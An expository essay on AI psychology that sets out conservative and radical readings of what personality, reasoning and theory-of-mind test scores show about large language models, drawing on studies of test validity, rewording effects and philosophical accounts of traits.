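# Whether large language models have psychological traits: the conservative and radical positions in AI psychology

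## The two positions and the terms of the dispute

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, trained on an enormous body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Because the models can answer written questions, researchers now give them tests that psychologists designed for people, including personality questionnaires, reasoning puzzles, and short stories that check whether a reader can work out what a character believes. This work is called AI psychology or machine psychology. Researchers in the field agree about many of the results but disagree about what those results are evidence of.

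The Big Five are the broad dimensions on which personality psychologists describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. On a Big Five questionnaire, the respondent rates statements about being considerate, forgiving or quarrelsome from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The agreeableness score is the average rating across the agreeableness statements, with the ratings for quarrelsomeness reversed. A model might score 4.5 on agreeableness where a human sample averages 3.8.

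On a conservative reading, we have learned only that the model picked answers typical of a very agreeable person. On a radical reading, the answers are evidence that the model *is* agreeable, meaning that it has a lasting tendency to be warm and accommodating. That tendency should also appear in other situations, for instance if the model gives way when a user disputes a correct answer.

On the conservative position, tests on language models justify only statements about how the models perform compared with humans. On the radical position, test behaviour can be evidence that a model itself has psychological traits. The terms are not political. They describe two ways to interpret a score, and the same researcher may interpret a reasoning test one way and a personality questionnaire the other.

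Both definitions are weaker than they may look. A conservative holds that the tests do not show that models have traits, but need not believe that models lack them. Ivanova (2024), for example, lists fourteen rules for testing models in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* and expressly leaves aside whether anyone should ascribe mental capacities to a machine. A radical holds that a test could show traits, but need not believe that any existing test has done so. Both positions are about evidence, whereas the nearest pair of terms in the philosophical literature, inflationism and deflationism, concerns the models themselves. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defines inflationism as the view that at least some attributions of mentality to language models are accurate or appropriate, and deflationism as the denial of that view. Someone could therefore think that questionnaires are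 worthless and still be an inflationist on other grounds.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) puts the conservative case more sharply, calling it "an ontological error" to treat a model's scores on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits. But it adds a condition, that the inference lacks a warrant "without theory and validation showing that the same latent trait is being measured". This implies that the inference could be justified, and much of the dispute is about what that would take.

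Radical wording is common, but its meaning is often unclear. *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023) reports questionnaire results under the sentence "LLMs exhibit distinct personality traits", which may be a claim about models or just shorthand for the scores. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) defend such wording in *Machine Psychology*. They argue that psychologists explain human behaviour by unobservable states that match no specific set of neurons, and keep doing so because the explanations work. Psychological terms are also justified for models if they explain patterns in behaviour that a description of the circuitry leaves obscure. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, reaches a related view about beliefs and desires rather than traits, suggesting that it may be reasonable to attribute them to models in a limited and graded way.

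Many working researchers seem to prefer a view between the two positions. Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, assume that models acquire psychological traits "metaphorically speaking" from their training text, which holds "sediments" of the personalities, values and biases of the many people who wrote it. On this view, questionnaires reveal the traits that models "exhibit (or mimic)". Serapio-García and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, similarly write of "synthetic" traits, and *From Minds to Models* (2026) describes models as carrying a "fingerprint" of human psychology without having a psychology.

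The metaphor settles less of the dispute than it seems to, because Pellert and colleagues also make a literal, testable claim: that the acquired traits can influence what a model does in later tasks, with consequences for real people. If this is true, a model has something that lasts, varies from model to model and shapes behaviour across situations, and a radical can argue that this is literally a trait. Otherwise, all that remains is a resemblance between two sets of answers, which conservatives already accept. Some papers include both positions. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) concludes that models show "coherent and relatively stable psychological-like profiles", but acknowledges that the profiles may reflect common patterns of language and that their validity is uncertain.

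The same paper argues that because models lack consciousness and emotions, their profiles may be simulated. But we can ask whether models have traits without settling whether they are conscious. Shevlin points out that psychologists routinely speak of unconscious attitudes and motivations, and study insects without first deciding whether insects are conscious.

### How a model comes to choose an answer

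A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In the first and longest phase of training, developers run the model over existing text and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. This phase doesn't give the model a single voice, because the text comes from millions of people. A well-trained model can continue a saint's diary or a troll's forum post. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) raises this as a problem for questionnaires, which assume a respondent with agency, whereas a model's answers reflect many characters from its training data.

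Post-training then turns this general text predictor into an assistant with a characteristic manner. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), developers either train the model further on examples of a behaviour or use rewards, which means scoring the model's own outputs and making higher-scoring ones more likely. The effect can be large even when the model's ability hardly changes. Shevlin notes that the model behind the first ChatGPT was not a major advance in raw capability, and that fine-tuning for conversation, together with free public access, made the difference.

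So "the model is agreeable" is ambiguous from the start. It could be about the weights, which can produce many speakers, or about one character, the polite assistant that post-training installed. A company that rewards helpful and courteous replies will get a character that ticks the boxes for helpfulness and courtesy. Whether that debunks the score or explains how the trait got there is one of the things the two sides disagree about. (Nobody thinks a person's good manners are fake because the parents insisted on them.)

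A model's questionnaire answers also depend on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. The prompt includes the questionnaire item, the instructions for answering, and often a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user does not see. A prompt can also assign a role, and a model told to play a surly prison guard will answer as that character. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat a questionnaire result as a property of a model under a specific system prompt rather than a fundamental property of the model.

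Last, there is chance. The model delivers probabilities, and software draws the answer from them. If $z_k$ is the raw score that the model computes for answer $k$, the probability of drawing that answer is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a number that the researcher sets. Say that at $T = 1$ the model gives 60% to "5", 30% to "4" and 10% to "3". Over many draws the item averages 4.5. As $T$ goes to zero the software picks the likeliest answer every time, and the item scores a flat 5. At $T = 2$ the probabilities even out and the average drops to about 4.3. The model has not changed at all between these three results. Human answers wobble too, but no experimenter has a dial for the wobble, and a score from a model means little until the researcher reports the setting.

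People often argue that a large language model just predicts the next token, so it is a mistake to attribute traits to it. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that such claims need more justification than they usually get. That seems right, because "predicts the next token" describes what developers trained the model to do and leaves open what happens inside it when it does that well. But a description of the training can't show that it produced traits, either.

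### What it means to measure a trait

A psychological trait is a lasting characteristic, such as extraversion or intelligence, that shows in behaviour across many situations. Theorists of human personality, too, disagree about whether a trait causes the behaviour or merely summarises it.

Traits are not directly observable, so psychologists work through constructs. A construct is the attribute that a test's designers set out to measure. They notice that people who agree with one statement about being considerate tend to agree with the others, and they account for the pattern with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model posits to explain correlations among answers. In the simplest version, person $i$'s answer to item $j$ is

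$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the item's average, $\theta_i$ is the person's level of agreeableness, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the item depends on agreeableness, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the answer. The equation describes differences between respondents, so researchers can't fit it to a single model that takes the test once. To fit it to language models, they must assemble a population from many models or many prompts and define what counts as a "respondent."

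Psychologists also judge a test by its reliability and construct validity. Reliability is how consistently the test gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct. A test can be highly reliable without having any construct validity. For example, if a model answers "5" to every item, its scores are perfectly consistent but don't measure the construct.

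For tests of ability, the corresponding distinction is between performance, which is what a system does on the test, and competence, which is its underlying ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for people, who make mistakes even in grammar and arithmetic they have fully mastered. A model can also perform below its competence. Adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves many models' reasoning scores, so their scores without the phrase underestimated their ability.

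A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Ivanova gives the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentence pairs that the computer scientist Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2012 and that seemed to require knowledge of the world. One question asks what is too small if the trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it's too small. The answer is the suitcase, but if "small" is changed to "large", the answer becomes the trophy. By 2020 language models were getting over 90% right. Elazar and colleagues then cut the sentences down until they no longer gave any basis for an answer, for instance by deleting everything before "because". A model that relied on understanding the sentence should have fallen to chance, but the models stayed above it because they could still associate the remaining words with the right answer. Their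 high scores on the full sentences therefore partly reflected word associations rather than understanding.

### From GPT-3 to machine psychology

The idea of studying machines by their behaviour predates the current models. In *The Psychological Science of Artificial Intelligence*, Yan and Zhang (2026) consider the field's earliest paper to be a 1956 one by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, about a program that used rules of thumb to find proofs of theorems, much as people do. They rank "Machine Behaviour", a 2019 article in *Nature*, among the best later examples. In it, the scientist Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues called for empirical study of how AI systems act in society and warned against excessive anthropomorphism.

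Psychological testing of language models became practical with OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, which could take the tests in ordinary English. In 2022 Miotto and colleagues gave it standard tests of personality and values, and the review *Exploring the Frontiers of LLMs in Psychological Applications* (2024) reports that they found traits and values similar to those of human samples. The same year, Sap and colleagues found that GPT-3 struggled with theory-of-mind tasks, which test the ability to infer what others believe. In 2023 Binz and Schulz reported that it shared some human cognitive biases. Later models did much better at theory of mind, and many of the biases largely disappeared, though Hagendorff and colleagues caution that the newer models' training data may have included the test items.

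*Machine Psychology* turned these scattered experiments into a research programme. It proposes treating models as participants in psychology experiments and asking what constructs explain their behaviour, instead of just ranking them on benchmarks. Researchers predict in advance that a system with construct X should show behaviour Y, and that a system without it should show behaviour Z. This leaves open whether something other than X could produce Y, and whether the absence of Y shows that X is absent. The programme is radical in that it aims to infer constructs, but Hagendorff and colleagues put little trust in questionnaires. They note that self-reports are of questionable reliability even in humans, and the four research areas they concentrate on (biases, social interaction, language and learning) leave out personality inventories.

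### The steps from a score to a trait

With people, psychologists rarely have to spell out how they get from a score to a trait. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, explains why. When a child passes a test that adults pass, we credit the child with the same kind of thinking because evolutionary biology and brain research independently tell us that the two are built alike. To a lesser degree this holds for crows. It does not hold for a system with no shared ancestry that has read much of the internet, so with a model each step needs its own support:

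1. The model obtained this score, in this version, with this prompt and these settings.
2. The comparison with people is fair. For raw scores, that means like conditions. For a comparison of agreeableness itself it also means measurement invariance, that is, the items relate to the construct in the same way in both populations.
3. The score reflects a stable disposition, which survives rewording, reordering and a change of topic.
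4. The disposition predicts what the model does outside the test.
5. Something inside the model corresponds to the trait and produces the behaviour, so that altering it alters the behaviour.
6. The model has general intelligence.

A conservative asserts the first step and, cautiously, the raw-score half of the second. Radicals start at the third step and disagree about how far they must go. Those who think a trait is only a dependable pattern of behaviour can stop at the fourth, but those who think traits are causes need the fifth. The sixth step concerns tests of ability rather than questionnaires. Microsoft researchers came close to taking it in 2023, when they described GPT-4 as an early version of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, roughly human-level ability) based only on its behaviour.

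The second step can fail even if the next three hold. A model might have a steady disposition that predicts its conduct and has a traceable inner cause, but matches no human trait. A questionnaire designed for humans would then mislabel that disposition or miss it.

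## Comparing models with humans without attributing traits

Suppose a language model answers 18 of 20 questions correctly where a group of people averages 15. A conservative reports only that the model outscored the people. That report can mislead even when the arithmetic is right, because the comparison may be unfair. The model may have seen the questions in training, received worked examples that the people didn't get, or had its answers marked by another model.

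### Conditions for a fair comparison

Ivanova's default is to test models and people under the same conditions. If people need instructions to do well on a test, the model should get the same instructions. If people do well without practice, a model that needs practice examples in its prompt has not reached their level. Researchers can depart from this default, but they should report and justify the difference. They also need to watch for details of the prompt that hardly affect people, such as dialect, vocabulary and punctuation. These can change a model's answers because they may cue it to imitate a particular kind of internet user.

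Researchers often take less care with the human half of the comparison. They tend to assume that people would pass a test, whereas Ivanova recommends giving people the same items and wording as the model. *Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities* (Zhong, Song and Li, 2026) reviews 101 studies of models on classic cognitive tests, and some of the human baselines it describes are weak. One team compared ten models with ten people. Another estimated human accuracy on a card-sorting test at about 77%, using the average error counts in a 1997 paper.

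The choice of human comparison group can also reverse the result. In the Divergent Association Task, a creativity test, participants list words that are as unrelated as possible. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored above the average of a large human sample but below the average of that sample's more creative half. Psychologists also recruit too many of their participants from educated people in rich, industrialised democracies. Ivanova adds that this population wrote a disproportionate share of the training text, so a model may resemble them more than it resembles other people. A fair report therefore names the group that the model outscored.

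The items have to be new to the model. A famous item is almost useless, even if lightly reworded, because a model trained on many copies of the item about the trophy and the suitcase can still answer by association when the trophy becomes a prize. More than a tenth of the original Winograd items had simple associative solutions, so Sakaguchi and colleagues had online workers write thousands of new ones and used software to filter out those that could be solved by word association. Model scores fell substantially on the new set, but writing items in bulk had also introduced typing errors, bad grammar and unwarranted assumptions, for instance that someone who is good at maths is probably a professor.

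Good control questions help show what a score reflects. Street and colleagues, whose study Zhong and colleagues rate highly, tested whether GPT-4 could follow nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla knows, up to six levels deep. A model might pass just by being good at long, nested sentences, so the team added factual questions with equally deep nesting but no mental states, such as where one box is in relation to several others. People got 97.5% of the factual questions and 90.4% of the belief questions right, while GPT-4 got 94.3% and 88.6%. Separate scores are more informative than a single total because they show that the belief questions were harder for both, by about seven points for people and six for the model.

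Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but open answers are hard, so many researchers now use a language model to mark them. Ivanova considers this risky because the marker may misjudge the same items that the tested model gets wrong. When Vinchon and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the creativity of stories, its ratings barely correlated with human ones. Scoring rules can also bias the result. Creativity tests often award points for the number of ideas and the amount of detail, and Zhong and colleagues point out that this favours a system that can keep producing text.

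Other researchers must also be able to repeat the comparison, so Ivanova wants every report to include the experiment's materials, settings and date. Repeating it is nearly impossible with closed models, whose developers publish neither the weights nor the training data. Nobody outside the company can check whether the test was in the training data, and the company may change or withdraw the model. Ivanova sees a case for limiting basic research to open models, but she accepts testing closed ones for practical purposes such as finding safety risks.

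### Seven requirements and 25 studies

*Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024) adapts the professional standards for testing people into seven requirements for testing language models. It checks 25 studies from June 2022 to September 2023 against them.

| Requirement | What researchers must do | What the 25 studies did |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Show that scores hold up when they repeat or reword the test | Methods varied; of the teams that reordered the answer options, only one found evidence of reliability |
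| Validity | Show that the test measures the intended construct | Most gave no evidence |
| Suitability | Use a format that the model can handle | Most did, but no team that turned a physical task into text showed that the new version was valid |
| Undisclosed items | Keep the test material out of the training data | Nine altered the items; one of them showed that the altered version still worked |
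| Validity for every model | Validate the test on each model in a comparison | One of the ten studies concerned did this thoroughly |
| Valid translation | Validate each language version | One of two multilingual studies used validated translations |
| Transparency | Let others repeat the whole procedure | Two fully succeeded; many others tested closed models |

No study gave evidence on all seven, even though Löhn and colleagues gave the top grade for any evidence at all. Seventeen of the 25 studies tested only GPT-3 or later GPT models. The studies were done early in the field, and later ones may have done better.

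Löhn and colleagues wrote the list for researchers who want to measure constructs, so a conservative can drop some of it. A researcher who claims only that a model gave more correct answers than people did doesn't have to show that the questions measure intelligence. If a pocket calculator and a child take the same arithmetic test, we can report that the calculator scored higher without taking a view on whether it understands mathematics. Löhn and colleagues advise against comparing the test results of humans and models at all for now, because the constructs may differ between the two. This seems too strong, since that possibility is a good reason not to compare levels of agreeableness but doesn't prevent us from comparing how many sums each got right.

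Reliability still matters to the conservative. Setting the temperature to zero makes scores perfectly repeatable but, as Löhn and colleagues note, captures only a small part of the model's behaviour. It also doesn't remove sensitivity to wording, so the researcher needs several phrasings of each item. Löhn and colleagues argue that a reworded test is a new test and needs fresh evidence of validity. The conservative can deal with this more easily by giving the reworded items to people as well and comparing scores on those.

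Some researchers treat a model as one test-taker, while others treat it as a whole population. Saying that a model beat 80% of people takes the first approach, and comparing the spread of its answers with the spread of human answers takes the second. Park and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers to some items varied much as a human population's would, while on other items it gave the same answer every time. Researchers need to choose one approach and explain why.

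### What happens when researchers alter the items

Early tests of theory of mind showed that a few words can change the result. Kosinski found that large models passed tests using stories in which a container's label doesn't match its contents, and he argued that theory of mind had emerged in these models. When Ullman made trivial changes to such stories, models failed. One change made the container transparent, so a character could see what was inside regardless of the label. Hu and colleagues report that models ignored the transparency and gave absurd answers.

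Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, ran a similar check on moral judgment. Dillion and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement in the pattern of ratings and 0 is no relation. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the scenarios were too close to the models' training text. For 30 of them, they wrote a second version that kept most of the words but changed the meaning, sometimes by altering a single letter.

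A sample of 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times each: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained further on about 10 million human answers from 160 experiments. They claimed that it could simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in words.

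On the original scenarios, each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average rating moved by 2.20 points per scenario between the two versions. Centaur's moved by 1.25, Llama's by 1.18, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Some of the scenarios, in shortened form, were:

| Original / reworded scenario | People's mean rating | GPT-4o-mini's mean rating |
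|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner / key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Driving an hour / a second out of one's way for a friend | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

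As the last row shows, not every rewording reversed the moral verdict, and some changed more than one word. Some reworded scenarios were also bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. The instructions told both people and models that surprising words were not errors, which makes it less likely that the models took "shave" for a misprint of "shame". A more serious problem is that the models' prompts included example scenarios with ratings, following Dillion and colleagues' procedure, while the instructions for people did not. By Ivanova's standard, people and models were therefore tested under different conditions, which could have affected how the models used the scale.

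Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise by similarity of text rather than of meaning. This fits the data well for the two GPT models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.99, against 0.54 for people. The correlations for Llama and Centaur were 0.80 and 0.83, and their difference from people was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. However, in another analysis that related new ratings to old, a single line for people and model combined fitted the data significantly worse than separate lines for each. So the ratings from Llama and Centaur reflected some of the changes in meaning, but not in the way people's ratings did. Centaur's extra training on human answers gave it no clear advantage over plain Llama.

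These are older models, and newer evidence is more favourable. Zhong and colleagues retested GPT-5.4, with its extended reasoning mode switched off, on tasks from 14 of the studies in their review. They repeated the original tests from ten studies, most of which had found models weak or unstable. For the other four, which had found models capable, they made small changes meant to preserve the logic. They changed character names, paraphrased the text, changed the order, added irrelevant details or used another answer format.

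GPT-5.4 mostly did well on the altered versions, scoring 81.97 out of 100 for verbal creativity, 92.86% on working memory and executive control, 88.46% on a set of neurocognitive tasks and 20 out of 20 on higher-order theory of mind. Its errors clustered in tasks that require retaining old information while updating it, such as recalling whether the current item matches one from several steps back. The paper's abstract reports "severe degradation" under small changes, but that description fits the older studies in the review much better than these four tests. However, the main text gives no scores for GPT-5.4 on the unaltered versions, so we can't tell how much the changes lowered its scores.

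Results on the repeated tests were more mixed. GPT-5.4 scored 92.7% on simple stories about false beliefs, but its performance remained unstable when it had to track beliefs through a conversation among several people or infer a character's beliefs from their actions. Its answers to story-based analogy problems still changed with the order of the options.

The GPT-5.4 results do not refute the moral-scenario study, because the two tested different things. Zhong and colleagues changed the wording and kept the logic, so answers should stay the same. Answers should usually change in the test by Schröder and colleagues, who kept most of the wording but changed the meaning. GPT-4o-mini's answers barely changed even then, so it would have done very well on a test of stability. A conservative who wants to report that a model matches people needs both checks.

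### Human tests on non-human subjects

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) revises the 2025 paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* and repeats its charge of an ontological error, a mistake about what kind of thing one is dealing with. It gives the example of a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot had died.

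The illustration rests on an account of how psychologists build a test. They start from a theory about how people differ, write items that should reflect those differences, try the items on a sample, and revise them until the answers group together as the theory predicts. The finished test helps them predict how other members of the same population will behave. Sühr and colleagues see two ways this can fail with a model. The model does not belong to the population, so its answers may not group in the same way (a failure of measurement invariance). The theory also may not fit the model, because it summarises the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives.

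They also object that the usual comparisons are too easy to pass. In one reference sample, average human scores on the Big Five ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on the 1-to-5 scale. A model that answers "4" to every statement gets 4 on the ordinary items and 6 − 4 = 2 on the reversed ones, so it averages 3 if the questionnaire has equal numbers of each. That is within the human range, even though the model need not have processed the statements at all. A researcher could have interpreted an unusual score as a sign of an unusual personality. Evidence for a trait should come from a test that the model would probably fail if it lacked the trait.

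This is a strong argument about evidence, but "ontological error" overstates it. The heart-rate monitor example works because we already know that robots have no pulse, whereas whether models have traits is the point in dispute. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality. Their SAT example fits better. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, was designed for older adolescents, so it is a poor test for young children regardless of whether they can think. Sühr and colleagues establish that models' scores have no known meaning until someone validates the test on models.

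*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) draws on more than a century of research on animals to argue that human-centred tests can hide abilities as well as suggest ones that aren't there. A low score may therefore not show that a model lacks an ability. In one task used with dogs, an experimenter hides a treat in a movable container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog that the container is empty. Dogs often failed to find the treat, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container distracted the dogs, and studies with other measures now suggest that they do have the ability.

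For language models, Voudouris and colleagues give the example of arithmetic with large numbers. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, so a sum like 100100100 + 999999 reaches the model in chunks that don't line up with the digits. When researchers reduce this problem, performance improves greatly. Strachan and colleagues report a similar case from theory of mind tests, in which they compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 scored below people at recognising social blunders, but follow-up experiments traced part of the failure to the phrasing of the questions and the model's tendency to answer cautiously.

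The opposite mistake, inferring an ability from good performance alone, is at least as easy to make. Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from its owner. Voudouris and colleagues see a modern version in image-recognition systems, some of which outperform people at naming objects until someone alters the images in ways people can't see.

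All this complicates the rule of equal treatment. A dog and a toddler can be given the same container and screen but face different tasks. Ivanova accommodates this by allowing differences in treatment that researchers justify. But researchers would have to explain why awkward tokens make it harder for models to show arithmetical ability, rather than being one of the reasons models are bad at arithmetic. They can't do that without some idea of what arithmetical ability is.

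### Whether the conservative position holds together

That idea is a construct, and the conservative was supposed to do without constructs. The same difficulty arises whenever a researcher has to decide what is fair. Löhn and colleagues describe fairness in testing as limiting influences on the score that are irrelevant to the construct. Whether a new character name or a transparent container should matter depends on what the questions are for. Two conservatives who disagreed about that could not use scores to settle it.

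The names of tests can also mislead. Most readers will take "The model outscored people on a theory-of-mind test" to mean that the model is good at working out what others think, even though it sounds like a plain report of performance. The test's designers chose the stories and the correct answers with that ability in mind. Kocijan and colleagues similarly concluded from the Winograd schemas that researchers shouldn't rely on a perceived connection between a task and the method for solving it.

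A model's score on 20 stories is interesting mainly because we expect the model to do about as well on the next 20. In expecting this, we credit the model with a disposition, which is the third step on the way to a trait. Conservatives who follow Ivanova's advice on method also end up collecting evidence for the radical view. She recommends testing a model on many tasks that differ in content and format, because success on 20 varied reasoning tasks makes it more plausible that the model "possesses logical reasoning" than success on one.

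A conservative can answer most of this by limiting each claim to a defined range of tasks. The test's name then serves only as a label, and the conservative reports that on stories of this kind, written to these rules and presented under these conditions, the model chose the answer marked correct more often than this group of people did. Whoever wrote the rules may have had the construct in mind, but the conservative isn't attributing it to the model. The model does have a disposition to get such questions right, but we don't ordinarily call a calculator's disposition to get sums right a psychological trait.

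Statistics can support the step to new questions without any theory of the mind. If researchers draw $n$ questions at random from a defined pool and the model gets a share $\hat p$ of them right, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the whole pool is approximately

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

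For the model that got 18 out of 20, this gives a range from about 70% to 97%. The people averaged 15 out of 20, or 75%, which is inside that range. So although the model outscored them on those 20 questions, its lead may not hold for the whole pool.

The reply works, but the calculation requires a random draw from a clearly defined pool, and psychological test items seldom come from one. Schröder and colleagues chose their 30 scenarios, and scholars wrote the fewer than 300 original Winograd items by hand. The pool must also be defined before testing. If researchers could exclude stories with transparent containers after a model failed them, no result could count against the claim.

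The larger problem is that the claim doesn't generalize to other tasks. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition test sets from scratch, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. However, Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. People and language models learned from very different material, so a model that beats people on one task may do worse than them on another. People use human exams to predict performance elsewhere, and a good bar exam result is some evidence that a person can practise law. Models have also taken the bar exam, to wide publicity, and Sühr and colleagues mention this alongside the case of three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. A strict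 conservative isn't to blame for that misplaced trust, but can offer lawyers little guidance beyond advising a separate test for each kind of legal work.

A conservative can reduce this limitation by comparing the model with people on new kinds of task and in new formats. But as the model succeeds on a wider range of tasks, the claim becomes less like the one about the calculator. Someone who finds that a model reasons correctly across many unrelated tasks, and predicts that it will do so on the next one, but still denies that it has a trait, needs to explain what else having a trait would involve.

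## What it would be for a language model to have a trait

What it means for a language model to have a trait depends on what a trait is, and psychologists disagree about that even for people. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, defend the least demanding view. For them, "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period Mary performed many arrogant acts, compared with a norm for such acts. The trait summarizes what she did. It can help predict what she will do, but it doesn't explain her behavior. Buss and Craik compare it to the brittleness of glass. A glass shatters because of its molecular structure, and "brittle" only sums up how it behaves. Similarly, someone may take charge after an accident because of their genes or their social role, and "dominant" sums up many acts of that kind.

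If traits are summaries of acts, a radical needs no evidence from inside the model, but a questionnaire wouldn't be enough. To find out which acts count, Buss and Craik had students think of people they knew with a given trait and write down things those people had done. Other judges then rated how typical each act was of the trait. They rated readily doing the dishes after dinner as highly typical of agreeableness, and arriving on time for a meeting as only marginally typical. Language models don't do things like wash dishes, so a researcher would need a new list of acts and would then have to count what a model does over many real tasks. Agreeableness may also be a difficult trait to start with, because the judges' average agreement with one another about it was only 0.12, compared with 0.20 to 0.44 for the other five traits.

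Other psychologists hold that traits are inner causes of behaviour. They point out that the same traits appear in cultures where people behave very differently, that traits last for decades while circumstances change, and that identical twins have similar traits. It is unclear why any of this would be true if traits were only summaries of behaviour. The causal view risks circularity, as when we say that a woman gave an order because she is dominant, and that she is dominant because she gives orders. Boag (2011), in *Explanation in personality psychology*, discusses this problem along with reification (treating a label as a thing), and doubts that traits are adequate as explanations.

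Frameworks such as the Big Five predict important life outcomes, but they mainly describe how people differ without explaining what produces the differences (Lukaszewski et al., 2020). So a conservative who demands an inner cause before calling a model agreeable is asking for something the Big Five don't provide for people either. For people, though, twin studies and the stability of traits over decades suggest that there is a cause to find. Language models have no twins or childhoods to study, so a radical who thinks traits are causes needs other evidence. Some philosophers identify a disposition with whatever produces the behaviour, so that brittleness is a kind of molecular bonding. If they are right, researchers could find the trait itself by looking inside a model.

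### Four accounts of mental states

Philosophers have worked out similar choices in more detail for beliefs and desires. Their accounts matter here because many traits seem to involve such attitudes. An agreeable person wants to get along with others, and someone who gives in out of indifference isn't agreeable in the same sense. *What is an Attitude?* proposes that attitudes are themselves traits, just as honesty is.

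Dispositionalism is the account closest to ordinary talk about personality. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*, argues that having an attitude is mainly a matter of being disposed to behave in ways that ordinary people regard as characteristic of it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so when asked, look there when they want one, and offer one to a thirsty guest. People can match such a profile more or less closely, so there are cases in between having an attitude and lacking it. Schwitzgebel models this account of attitudes on personality traits. According to his *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, to have a trait is "really nothing more than to match" a stereotype of this kind.

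A dispositionalist could therefore call a model partly agreeable, though saying the right things would make it only slightly so. Schwitzgebel (2017) argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that people who endorse the statement that the working poor deserve respect don't fully believe it unless they also act on it. A model that rates itself 5 for considerateness has only endorsed a statement. The stereotypes also include feelings. A quick-tempered person is disposed to feel frustration as well as to express it, so a model that felt nothing could match only the outward part of that stereotype.

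Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex ways that beliefs and desires explain best. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes the system's desires as the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs as whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. What goes on inside the system isn't directly relevant. Dennett was happy to say that a chess computer wants to win, and he meant this as more than a manner of speaking, because he thought such descriptions pick out real patterns that a purely physical description would miss. For a language model to have desires in this sense, its behaviour must be orderly enough that "it wants to keep the user happy" is more informative than a list of its answers.

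Cappelen and Dever defend an especially generous view of this type, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. They argue that when we say a model answered our question, as we do every day, we mean it literally. Answering makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so we are justified in ascribing those to the model. A conservative can reply that we also say a calculator gave us the answer, and nobody thinks this commits us to any claim about the calculator's intentions.

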